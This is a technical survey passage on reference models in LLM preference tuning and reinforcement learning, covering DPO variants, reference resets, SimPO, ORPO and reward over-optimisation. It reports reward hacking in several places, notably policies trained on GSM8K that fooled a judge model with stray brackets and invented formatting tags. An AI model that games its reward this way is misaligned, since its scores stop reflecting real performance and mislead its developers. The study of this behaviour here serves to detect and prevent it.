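In December 2025 Wu and Echarghaoui tested mixtures of seven reference models, where they say earlier work had never used more than two. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with references ranging from that model itself to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-Medium, including Llama, Mistral and Yi models. They compared DPO using each reference alone with several ways of mixing all seven, on UltraFeedback and on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety.

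The mixtures differed in how they weighted their references. MRPO's original rule gives more weight to references with a large margin on the current training pair, whichever answer they prefer. Wu and Echarghaoui object that this sets the weights on the same pairs used for training. They tried four alternatives. Two use validation pairs, weighting each reference by the average size of its margins or by its accuracy. A third uses the size of its margins on the previous batch. The fourth picks one reference per batch and favours those whose batches improved validation accuracy.

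On SafeRLHF, DPO with any of six single references beat every mixture, but DPO with Phi-3 did not. Phi-3 often ranked pairs wrongly by large margins, and weights based on margin size gave it most of the influence, so those mixtures did about as badly as Phi-3 alone. On UltraFeedback, the same six references beat every mixture except MDPO with accuracy-based weights. This exception is uncertain because the paper also lists that method among those that failed to train on UltraFeedback.

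Those failures were numerical, with training producing invalid gradients within a few batches. Wu and Echarghaoui suspect that the harmonic mixture is very sensitive to small changes in the references' log-probabilities. This can't be quite right, because a change in one reference's log-probability changes the mixture's by at most the same amount. Some of the failures may come from the implementation, and they are weak evidence against mixing itself.

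Wu and Echarghaoui conclude more broadly that the choice of a single reference hardly matters. A reference's own accuracy had little relation to the accuracy of the policy trained against it, with a correlation of 0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 on UltraFeedback. They therefore see the reference as a check on grammar and coherence, while the preference pairs supply nearly all of what the policy learns. They compare the reference's role to that of zero in ridge regression, a statistical method that pulls estimated coefficients towards zero to keep them stable, not because zero is thought to be correct.

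The comparison is apt only when the penalty is weak. A strong enough penalty makes ridge regression return coefficients near zero whatever the data, so the choice of target matters a great deal.

### What the two designs can support

Liu, Liu and Cohan found differences of several points between reference models, while Wu and Echarghaoui found almost none. The two groups studied the same question, but their experiments have little else in common.

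| | Liu, Liu and Cohan | Wu and Echarghaoui |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main policies | 7 billion parameters | 0.5 billion |
| Training pairs | about 64,000 | 5,000 |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 1 |
| $\beta$ | best of several for each reference | 0.1 throughout |
| Log-probabilities in the loss | total for the answer | average per token |
| Measure of success | win rate of new answers | ranking accuracy on held-out pairs |

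The value of $\beta$ may matter most. Wu and Echarghaoui divide each log-ratio by the length of the answer. For an answer of 300 tokens, a $\beta$ of 0.1 on the average log-ratio equals a $\beta$ of about 0.0003 on the total, far below any value in the other team's sweeps, where the Qwen2 model degenerated at 0.001. A reference margin of half a nat per token would change a pair's weight by only about 0.01. At that strength, different references should give nearly the same training run, and six of the seven did.

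By the same reasoning, the mixtures should have matched the single references, and Phi-3 should have done little harm. Wu and Echarghaoui attribute the mixtures' deficit to references that pull the policy in conflicting directions, but if those pulls were weak, the conflict would hardly matter. Short training may have made the results more subject to chance. With batches of 25 or 50 pairs, each run took only 200 or 100 steps, and accuracy rose and fell between measurements.

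The measure of success also matters, because ranking accuracy doesn't test what the policy writes. In the 2024 experiments with mistral-7b, training without a reference gave a ranking accuracy 9 points higher than DPO and a win rate 3 points lower. Anyone comparing the two on ranking accuracy alone would have chosen the method with the lower win rate. Wu and Echarghaoui average over tokens when they rank answers, which removes some of the effect of length, but they don't judge text the policy generates.

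Wu and Echarghaoui's results therefore support only the claim that most ordinary chat models work about equally well as references for ranking held-out pairs when a small policy trains briefly with a very weak pull towards the reference. They acknowledge that they didn't tune $\beta$, that their references had similar accuracy, and that a larger policy might behave differently. The 2024 results show that the reference can change the quality of answers by several points and can ruin a training run, but they don't establish which references will help, and all the win rates came from a judge model.

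The practical lesson for developers is to choose $\beta$ and the reference together. Pan and colleagues did so for 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. A better reference gave consistent gains, but most were smaller than the 4-point gain for mistral-7b.

### Earlier and gentler SFT checkpoints

Any checkpoint from an SFT run could serve as the reference. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, saved several checkpoints from early in a model's SFT run and ran DPO from each. AlpacaEval scores after DPO rose steeply with the first SFT steps and then levelled off. Most of the gain from SFT had come by step 150, after about 19,000 examples.

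They also lowered the SFT learning rate to keep the SFT model closer to the base model. This raised the length-controlled win rate after DPO from 17.3 to 19.4 for Llama 3 8B and from 15.6 to 21.5 for Mistral 7B, although the SFT models had differed by at most a point before DPO. A third experiment used other SFT losses that discourage large changes from the base model. One of them lowered Mistral 7B's SFT score from 6.7 to 6.2 but raised its score after DPO from 21.5 to 23.1. A better SFT model is therefore not always a better starting point for DPO.

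These runs presumably followed the usual practice of using each SFT checkpoint as both starting point and reference, so they can't separate their effects. But one result suggests that the starting point matters more. Wang and colleagues also ran SimPO from the ordinary and the gentler SFT models. For Llama 3 8B, the gentler SFT raised SimPO's win rate from 23.5 to 28.5, a larger gain than with DPO, even though SimPO has no reference that could have contributed.

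Other recent comparisons have the same problem. Cha and Cho, in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that a distilled model, a small one trained to imitate a larger one, makes a poor reference because it has lost rare behaviours. Using SmolLM2 models, they either distilled a 360-million-parameter model to 135 million parameters and then tuned the small model, or tuned the larger model before distilling it. Tuning first gave higher rewards with less variation between runs.

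The argument is plausible, since a policy seldom samples a behaviour that its starting model has lost, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from recovering it. But the two orders differ in the reference, the starting model and the size of the model during tuning. Even the team's simplified experiment, which uses mixtures of a few bell curves as models, starts each policy from its own reference. A fairer test would tune the small model twice from the same starting weights, changing only the reference.

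*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that DPO on a model for images and text converged slowly when the reference was the original checkpoint. Training went more smoothly when the model first underwent SFT on the preferred answers and the resulting model served as the reference. The paper attributes this to the reference matching the data better. But SFT also appears to have changed the model that DPO started from, which could also explain the improvement.

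### The base model as reference for an SFT policy

The most direct test of a base reference would train the same SFT model twice, once with itself as the reference and once with its base model. Such experiments seem rare. Four arXiv searches covering DPO and reinforcement learning found none, though they could have missed runs that a paper mentions only in an appendix. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* uses the base model as the reference only in runs that also start from the base model.

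*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the reference model in reinforcement learning from human feedback as a frozen copy of either the SFT model or the pretrained base model.

Judging by the mathematics, the policy in such an experiment would start reinforcement learning with a penalty for everything that SFT had changed. In the three-answer example, the SFT model is 0.59 nats from the base model, while the optimum against the base model at $\beta = 1$ is only 0.06 nats from it. Training would therefore cut refusals from 50% to 8% and raise chatting from 20% to 46%, although neither earns any reward. This would help if SFT had taught the model to refuse too often, but it would do harm if SFT had taught the model to refuse dangerous requests that the reward model doesn't recognise. At $\beta = 0.1$ the reward would outweigh the penalty, and the choice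 between the two references would hardly matter.

In DPO the effect would appear in the starting weights, $\sigma(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{base}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{SFT}}))$. Suppose SFT raised the margin on one pair by 20 nats and lowered it on another by 20. At $\beta = 0.1$, the pairs would start with weights of 0.12 and 0.88, so training would concentrate on the pair whose margin SFT had lowered. This might be a sensible use of the data, but, as in re-scoring, the base model's unfamiliarity with chat formatting would also affect the weights.

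The experiment would require little computation, because a developer who has both models could calculate their log-probabilities in advance. Most of the computation would go into searching for $\beta$ separately for each reference.

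## References that are updated during training or removed

In the experiments so far, the reference stayed the same throughout a training run. Some methods instead copy the policy into the reference as training proceeds, and others have no reference at all. Both changes weaken the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original SFT model, so something else has to keep it from drifting too far.

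### How repeated updates weaken the original anchor

Suppose a developer trains in rounds with the same reward and the same $\beta$, and uses each round's optimum as the reference for the next. Write $\pi_0$ for the original reference and $\pi_k$ for the optimum after $k$ rounds. Applying the formula for the optimum repeatedly gives

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{k\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/k}\Big)$$

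The $k$ rounds therefore have the same optimum as a single round against the original reference with $\beta/k$. For example, five rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.02$.

In the three-answer example, the SFT model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ each round doubles that answer's odds against the other two:

| Rounds completed | Probability of the correct answer | KL from that round's reference | KL from the SFT model | Equivalent $\beta$ in one round |
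|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

A developer who logged only the divergence from the current reference would never see more than 0.06 nats. After five rounds, the policy is 0.90 nats from the SFT model, more than four times the sum of the five rounds' divergences. For any one answer, the log-ratios from each round add up to the total log-ratio between the final policy and the SFT model. The divergences don't add up this way because each round's KL is an average over that round's policy, and the later policies give the correct answer far more often.

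Chatting and refusing earn the same reward, so refusals remain two and a half times as common as chatting, as they were in the original reference, no matter how many rounds are run.

New preference labels don't prevent the compounding, because DPO fits them as a change from the current reference, even if an earlier round already trained the same preference into that reference. In the Bayesian reading, the developer counts the same evidence once per round.

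### Updating the reference during DPO

DPO with a fixed reference gradually stops learning from a pair as the policy's margin on it pulls ahead of the reference's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the stale reference problem. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed a remedy called Trust Region DPO, or TR-DPO, which updates the reference in one of two ways. The hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every $\tau$ training steps. The soft update moves the reference part of the way towards the policy after every step:

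$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the weights of the two models and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary DPO has $\alpha = 0$.

At $\beta = 0.05$, a pair on which the policy has gained 60 nats has a weight of 0.05. A hard update makes the reference identical to the policy, so the weight jumps back to 0.5 and training pushes the two answers' probabilities apart again. With a soft update at $\alpha = 0.6$, the reference trails the policy by less than one step on average, so the weights should stay close to 0.5 throughout. The loss then does almost nothing to limit how far the policy moves, which depends instead on the learning rate and the number of steps.

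Gorbatovski and colleagues had another reason to expect the updates to help. They suspected that the loss surface flattens as the pair weights shrink, which would make it hard for training to reverse the usual fall in both answers' probabilities once it has begun. In a toy problem, averaged over 100 runs, DPO raised the probability of sequences outside the training data, while TR-DPO lowered it.

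On real tasks, they trained Pythia models with DPO and TR-DPO, and GPT-4 compared their answers to 500 test prompts. They used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\tau = 512$, values that had done well with the smallest model. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which TR-DPO won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Model | Update | Dialogue (HH), won–lost | Summaries (Reddit), won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | soft | 42.4–32.4 | 46.4–41.8 |
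| Pythia 2.8B | hard | 39.8–36.8 | 47.4–42.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | soft | 35.0–40.6 | 40.0–47.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | hard | 39.6–37.4 | 49.4–41.0 |
| Pythia 12B | soft | 40.0–36.0 | 43.8–45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | hard | 39.4–34.2 | 42.0–45.6 |

TR-DPO beat DPO in eight of the twelve comparisons, but most of its leads were smaller than about 8 points and could be chance with 500 prompts. The 8.4-point gain reported in the paper's summary is the hard update's lead with the 6.9B model on Reddit summaries. The soft update lost to DPO by almost as much on the same task.

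The gains look much larger for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft reference updates and 27.7% with hard ones. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO score from an earlier paper. A similar DPO run in the 2026 HyPO experiments reached 24.3%, which would reduce the gain to about 3 points.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* later compared DPO with and without reference updates on Reddit summaries, using a separate reward model as judge, and found little difference. Updating the reference lowered DPO's win rate by 0.4 and 1.4 points for two Pythia models and raised it by 1.2 and 1.8 points for two Qwen models.

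The best evidence for TR-DPO comes from comparing it with DPO at equal distance from the SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B at several values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 score the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The methods scored about the same at low divergence, but at high divergence DPO's scores fell while TR-DPO's held up. Lowering $\beta$ therefore did not have the same effect as updating the reference. The $\beta/k$ rule predicts no such difference, but it assumes that every round reaches its optimum, which training cannot do when the reference moves after every step or every few hundred steps.

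### Iterative DPO and models that label their own answers

TR-DPO uses the same preference pairs throughout training, whereas iterative DPO creates new pairs each round. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt, and a judge picks a better and a worse one. DPO then trains on these pairs, with the current policy as both the starting point and the reference.

A policy's own implicit reward can be used to rank its answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version called DICE, which starts from a model already trained with DPO. In each round, the policy generates 16 answers per prompt, and each answer's score is its log-ratio between the current policy and the reference from the previous round. DICE labels the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Half of the training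 pairs come from the original dataset, to limit the damage from bad labels.

The team also trained the same starting models for two more rounds on original pairs alone, with and without updating the reference. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting DPO model | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| Two rounds on old pairs | 5.0 | 21.0 |
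| Two rounds on old pairs, reference updated | 4.6 | 22.5 |
| Two rounds of DICE | 20.7 | 27.6 |

Updating the reference made little difference by itself, and it didn't prevent Zephyr's collapse on the old pairs. The new answers and their labels account for most of DICE's gain.

Self-labelling has a weakness that follows from the mathematics. Write $\pi_t$ for the policy after round $t$. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the implicit reward as the reward, and $\beta$ stays the same, then an ideal round gives

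$$\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)}$$

Each round repeats the previous change. No outside information enters the loop, so this repetition strengthens everything the first DPO run learned, including its mistakes.

A wrong reference in the first round can therefore do lasting harm. Re-scoring alone doesn't change the policy, but here the mistaken scores become training data. Suppose the developer starts with the three-answer policy trained against the SFT model, which refuses 38% of the time, and mistakenly scores its answers against the base model. Refusals then get the highest implicit reward, as in the earlier re-scoring, and one ideal round at $\beta = 1$ raises them to 66%. In the second round the developer uses the correct reference, the policy from the round before. Because the first round made refusals more likely,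 the new scores also favour them, and refusals rise to 84%.

Length bias is one example of such an error. With the plain implicit reward, the preferred answers in DICE's first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE subtracted a penalty per character, chosen to bring the average length difference close to zero. With only self-labelled data, this penalty raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate after one round from 13.3 to 18.9. Doubling the penalty lowered the win rate to 14.4 and shortened answers to an average of 876 characters.

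The labels were otherwise fairly good. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a classifier trained on the same preference data. This seems to contradict the finding by Razin and colleagues that implicit reward models generalise worse on general chat. The results may differ because the model was scoring its own answers, to which it already gave a fairly high probability. Even so, Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement from DICE after three rounds.

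### Resetting the reference in reinforcement learning

Developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, often for thousands of steps. A common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover later work), such training tends to stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty outweighs the reward. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) addresses this by occasionally replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy.

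NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes further training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team copied the policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. The first run became unstable at the end, and extending it without a reset caused a sharp drop in scores on programming problems. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, scores rose again. The final model scored about 15 points higher than the starting one in mathematics and 14 points higher in programming.

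This is weak evidence for the reference reset, since every reset also cleared the optimiser state, and later runs added data, changed the reward or sampled more answers. The penalty was also tiny. With NVIDIA's $\beta$ of 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats gives a penalty of 0.01, while a correct answer to a mathematics problem gets a reward of 1. The team's estimate of the divergence can spike when the policy samples a token that the reference considers much more likely, so the penalty may occasionally have mattered. But clearing the optimiser state could explain much of the recovery.

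The 2026 gradient-regularisation paper compares resets with a fixed reference under more controlled conditions. The team trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a learned reward model, then measured quality with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. They reset the reference every 200 steps and searched for the best $\beta$ for each method. The table gives the percentage of the policy's summaries that the stronger reward model preferred to a human-written one.

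| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

The team also tested the $\beta/k$ rule, under which a Pythia run with resets at $\beta = 0.3$ should match a fixed-reference run at $\beta = 0.06$ after about five rounds. The reward that training maximised was roughly equal at that point, but the run with resets scored clearly higher under the stronger reward model. No constant $\beta$ matched it. Keeping the original reference and lowering $\beta$ to $\beta/k$ in round $k$ worked better than a constant $\beta$, but not as well as resets.

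That last result is surprising, because in the ideal case the two objectives are the same apart from a constant factor. If the previous round reached its optimum, then

$$r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{k-1}} = k\Big[\,r - \frac{\beta}{k} \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big] + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales the gradients, so a constant factor has little effect. The advantage of resets must therefore come mostly from rounds that did not reach their optimum. After a reset, the penalty keeps the policy near the point that training had reached, whereas a lower $\beta$ only weakens the penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

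*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers a more specific explanation. When training continues after the reward has levelled off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles in regions where small changes in its weights barely affect the reward. The learned reward model was also more accurate on the policy's answers in these regions, so the next round began with a better signal. The paper suggests that TR-DPO misses this benefit because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

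Resets worked less well on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate rose from 16.9 with a fixed reference to 17.4 with resets, but it fell from 27.6 to 27.1 at 1.5 billion parameters and from 52.8 to 49.2 at 3 billion. The large gains may therefore be specific to summarisation.

### Why a fixed reference can stall training

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) gives a theoretical argument for resets. The argument starts from a model's coverage, the average number of samples needed to get a best answer. The paper constructs a problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples, yet a basic form of reinforcement learning takes exponentially long to come close to the maximum reward. During training, the best answer becomes extremely rare even though the average reward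 keeps rising.

A policy learns fastest from the answers it already gives often, so a common, fairly good answer can become far more likely than a rarer, better one. Once the better answer almost never appears, the policy has nothing to learn it from. In the problem studied, a KL penalty to the starting model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop this decline until the best answer has become exponentially rare.

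With resets, a developer can keep a strong penalty in each round and still reach a high reward. If every round reached its optimum, the shortfall from the maximum average reward after $k$ rounds would be at most

$$\frac{\beta \log C}{k}$$

where $C$ is the coverage of the starting model. With $C = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, 18 rounds would bring the average reward within 0.1 of the maximum. Huang and colleagues show that nearly the same bound holds if each round comes sufficiently close to its optimum. For most prompts, the policy then never gives a best answer less than half as often as the starting model did.

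Their full guarantees for GRPO-like algorithms assume a simplified model in which training adjusts only one layer of weights on top of fixed features, and the reward is a linear function of those features. The slow case is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often it occurs in language models.

The argument also assumes that the reward is the true goal. If the reward is faulty, an algorithm that efficiently maximizes it also efficiently finds the answers that exploit it, and after many resets the original model has little influence left to prevent this.

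### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

If the penalty fades anyway, developers may be able to leave it out, but experiments in the gradient-regularisation paper suggest that this depends on the reward. The paper lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models whose developers dropped the penalty for tasks with checkable answers, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. In the experiments, the team trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came from either a program that compared the final answer with the correct one or a small language model acting as judge. The table gives the true accuracy in per cent.

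| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge model, 0.5B | Judge model, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No KL penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |

When the program scored the answers, the penalty was useless or harmful. When the judge model scored them, the larger policy trained without a penalty ended up almost unable to solve the problems. Policies trained this way learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented formatting tags. The team didn't tune $\beta$ for these runs, so a weaker penalty might have harmed the small model less.

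NVIDIA found the KL penalty useful even when training on checkable answers. Without it, the policy's entropy fell sharply early in training, which left GRPO with too little variety among the sampled answers to compare. The penalty and a looser upper limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability each reduced the problem, and the final recipe used both. NVIDIA argues that the case against the penalty comes mostly from training that starts with a base model, which has to change a great deal before it reasons well. Moving far from the reference risks more damage when the model already reasons coherently.

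Training without a KL penalty still depends on the model it starts from. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that, without the penalty, a policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. *SAGE* (2026) argues that training with the penalty has a similar problem, in that the policy still can't reach reasoning the reference seldom produces. The formula for the optimum supports only part of that argument. A KL penalty preserves the reference's odds between equally good strategies, so it shouldn't make the common one more dominant. But training learns from sampled answers, so a strategy that never appears in the samples can't gain probability with or without the penalty.

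### The reference in PRIME

PRIME, introduced by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, combines reinforcement learning with the step scores that Yuan and colleagues derived from log-ratios. It trains two language models together, a policy and a scorer. The policy writes solutions, and a program marks them right or wrong. The scorer learns from these marks, and its reward is $\beta$ times its log-ratio to a reference. The same log-ratio, computed for each token, gives the policy a more detailed signal than the final mark. Both models and the reference start as copies of the initial model, and in the basic algorithm only the reference stays fixed.

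The scorer could instead use the running policy as its reference. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) does this for agents, using the policy from just before the current update. Because the scorer keeps training with either reference, switching references is closer to retraining the scorer than to re-scoring with it, and an ideal scorer would adapt to the new reference.

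A scorer cannot represent every reward. Its probabilities sum to one, so the scorer-to-reference ratio, averaged over the reference's own answers, is always 1. If the reference solves a problem 30% of the time, the ratio for correct solutions can average at most 3.3. If the reference is the running policy and already solves the problem 90% of the time, the limit is 1.1. The scorer can then raise the scores of correct solutions only slightly, and can distinguish them mainly by giving wrong ones low scores. Using the initial model as the reference allows a higher limit, but as training continues, that model becomes less like the policy whose solutions it helps to score.

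### SimPO and ORPO

Some preference-tuning methods drop the reference from the loss altogether. This saves the memory and time needed to run a second model, and it ties the reward directly to the probabilities with which the policy writes. *SimPO* (2024), short for Simple Preference Optimization, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

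$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\gamma$ is a positive margin by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the multiplier on the reference margin in the experiments by Chen, Malladi and colleagues.)

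ORPO, or Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, combines SFT and preference tuning in a single stage. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the policy's geometric mean probability per token, $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigg[\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log \sigma\Big(\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\bigg]$$

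The first term is ordinary SFT on the preferred answer. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, raises that answer's odds relative to those of the rejected answer.

### What does the reference's work

One purpose of the reference in DPO is to correct for answers that any model would assign a high or low probability, such as very short or very long ones. SimPO and ORPO instead correct for length by averaging log-probabilities over tokens. In the Great Wall example, the tuned policy gave the short answer a log-probability of −6 and the long one −40. If they have 2 and 25 tokens, the averages are −3 and −1.6, so the long answer now ranks higher.

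*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) states that SimPO's reward ranks answers by their likelihood during generation. In the example, this is true only of the likelihood per token, because the policy is still far more likely to write the short answer. Averaging over tokens corrects only for length. A reference model also lowers the score of stock phrases and raises the score of rare names, and neither method has a substitute for this.

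The reference model also sets a target for each pair. DPO tries to raise the policy's margin above the reference's margin, which differs from pair to pair, while SimPO applies the same $\gamma$ to all pairs. At $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the weight of the Great Wall pair is $\sigma(1 - 2 \times 1.4)$, or 0.14. It drops to 0.05 once the preferred answer is ahead by about 2 nats per token. At $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, it drops to 0.05 at a lead of only 0.6 nats. A larger $\beta$ makes a pair's weight fall at a smaller lead, which restrains the policy without measuring its distance from any other model.

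The reference also helps to keep the policy's writing fluent. In ORPO, the SFT term does this by pulling the policy towards the preferred answers in the dataset, which serve as the anchor instead of a model. Contrastive Preference Optimization, which also has no reference, adds a similar term to its loss. The SFT term penalises a policy that stops producing the preferred answers, but does not directly penalise it for also producing strange text. A KL penalty discourages strange text more than it discourages dropping preferred answers.

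SimPO has no reference term, so its anchor is the model it starts from, either an SFT model or a tuned chat model. Training stops before the policy has moved very far from that model. This explains why the gentler SFT in Wang and colleagues' experiments also helped SimPO. Liu, Liu and Cohan showed in a controlled test that simply deleting the reference from DPO works less well.

### Whether SimPO beats a well-tuned DPO

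SimPO became popular because it scored higher than DPO on chat benchmarks, and in the HyPO experiments it was 6.4 points ahead for Llama 3 8B. However, DPO may have had the wrong $\beta$, since later searches often found the best values far below the usual 0.1. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) also found that DPO improves as $\beta$ falls, but that results then vary more between runs. A short search can therefore easily miss DPO's best setting.

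The SimPO paper reports that its team tuned every baseline thoroughly. Yet its DPO score for Llama 3 8B is 18.2, the same score used as the baseline for TR-DPO, and the HyPO team's DPO score is about 6 points higher. The two teams may have differed in more than $\beta$, but the gap is about as large as SimPO's lead.

Comparisons of SimPO and DPO that tune each method separately give mixed results. In the Pre-DPO experiments, SimPO beat DPO when training started from an SFT model and lost narrowly when it started from an instruction-tuned model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with both methods on the same preference data. SimPO averaged 62.4 over a set of benchmarks and DPO averaged 63.4, even though the team tried several settings of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO.

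SimPO's more dependable advantage may be convenience. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* recommends it as the first method to try, mainly because its results change little with the settings and its answers are shorter. To isolate the effect of the reference, a comparison would have to give DPO the same length normalisation as SimPO. The paper tested such a version of DPO, which usually came second, so part of the difference between DPO and SimPO probably comes from how they treat length.

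## Measuring drift, reward hacking and improvement against a chosen model

SimPO and ORPO leave the reference model out of the loss, but developers still have to compare a SimPO policy with another model to tell how far it has moved or whether it has improved. These comparisons help them decide when to stop training, recognise reward hacking and predict what a model will forget. The results depend on the comparison model, which papers often call the "base" model even when it has already gone through SFT or preference tuning.

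### Over-optimisation curves

A proxy reward is a score that stands in for the true goal, such as a reward model's score used in place of human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising a policy too far against a proxy. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Then they plotted the gold score against the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model where training began.

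The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The curves peak where their slopes are zero, at $d = a/(2b)$ and $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so a smaller $b$ allows more optimisation before quality declines.

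The SFT model is the zero point on both axes because its divergence from itself is zero and Gao and colleagues shifted the reward scores so that its answers averaged zero.

KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, even with a fixed reference. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 60,000 answers moves only about 10 nats from the SFT model. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the SFT model before reaching its peak. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence and had an effect similar to stopping training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

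*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores. Neither paper offered a simple rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution. The gain over the reference is at most

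$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL budget in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt, so no policy can use the data to do better than the best of those. A budget of $K$ nats allows selection about as strict as picking the best of $e^K$.

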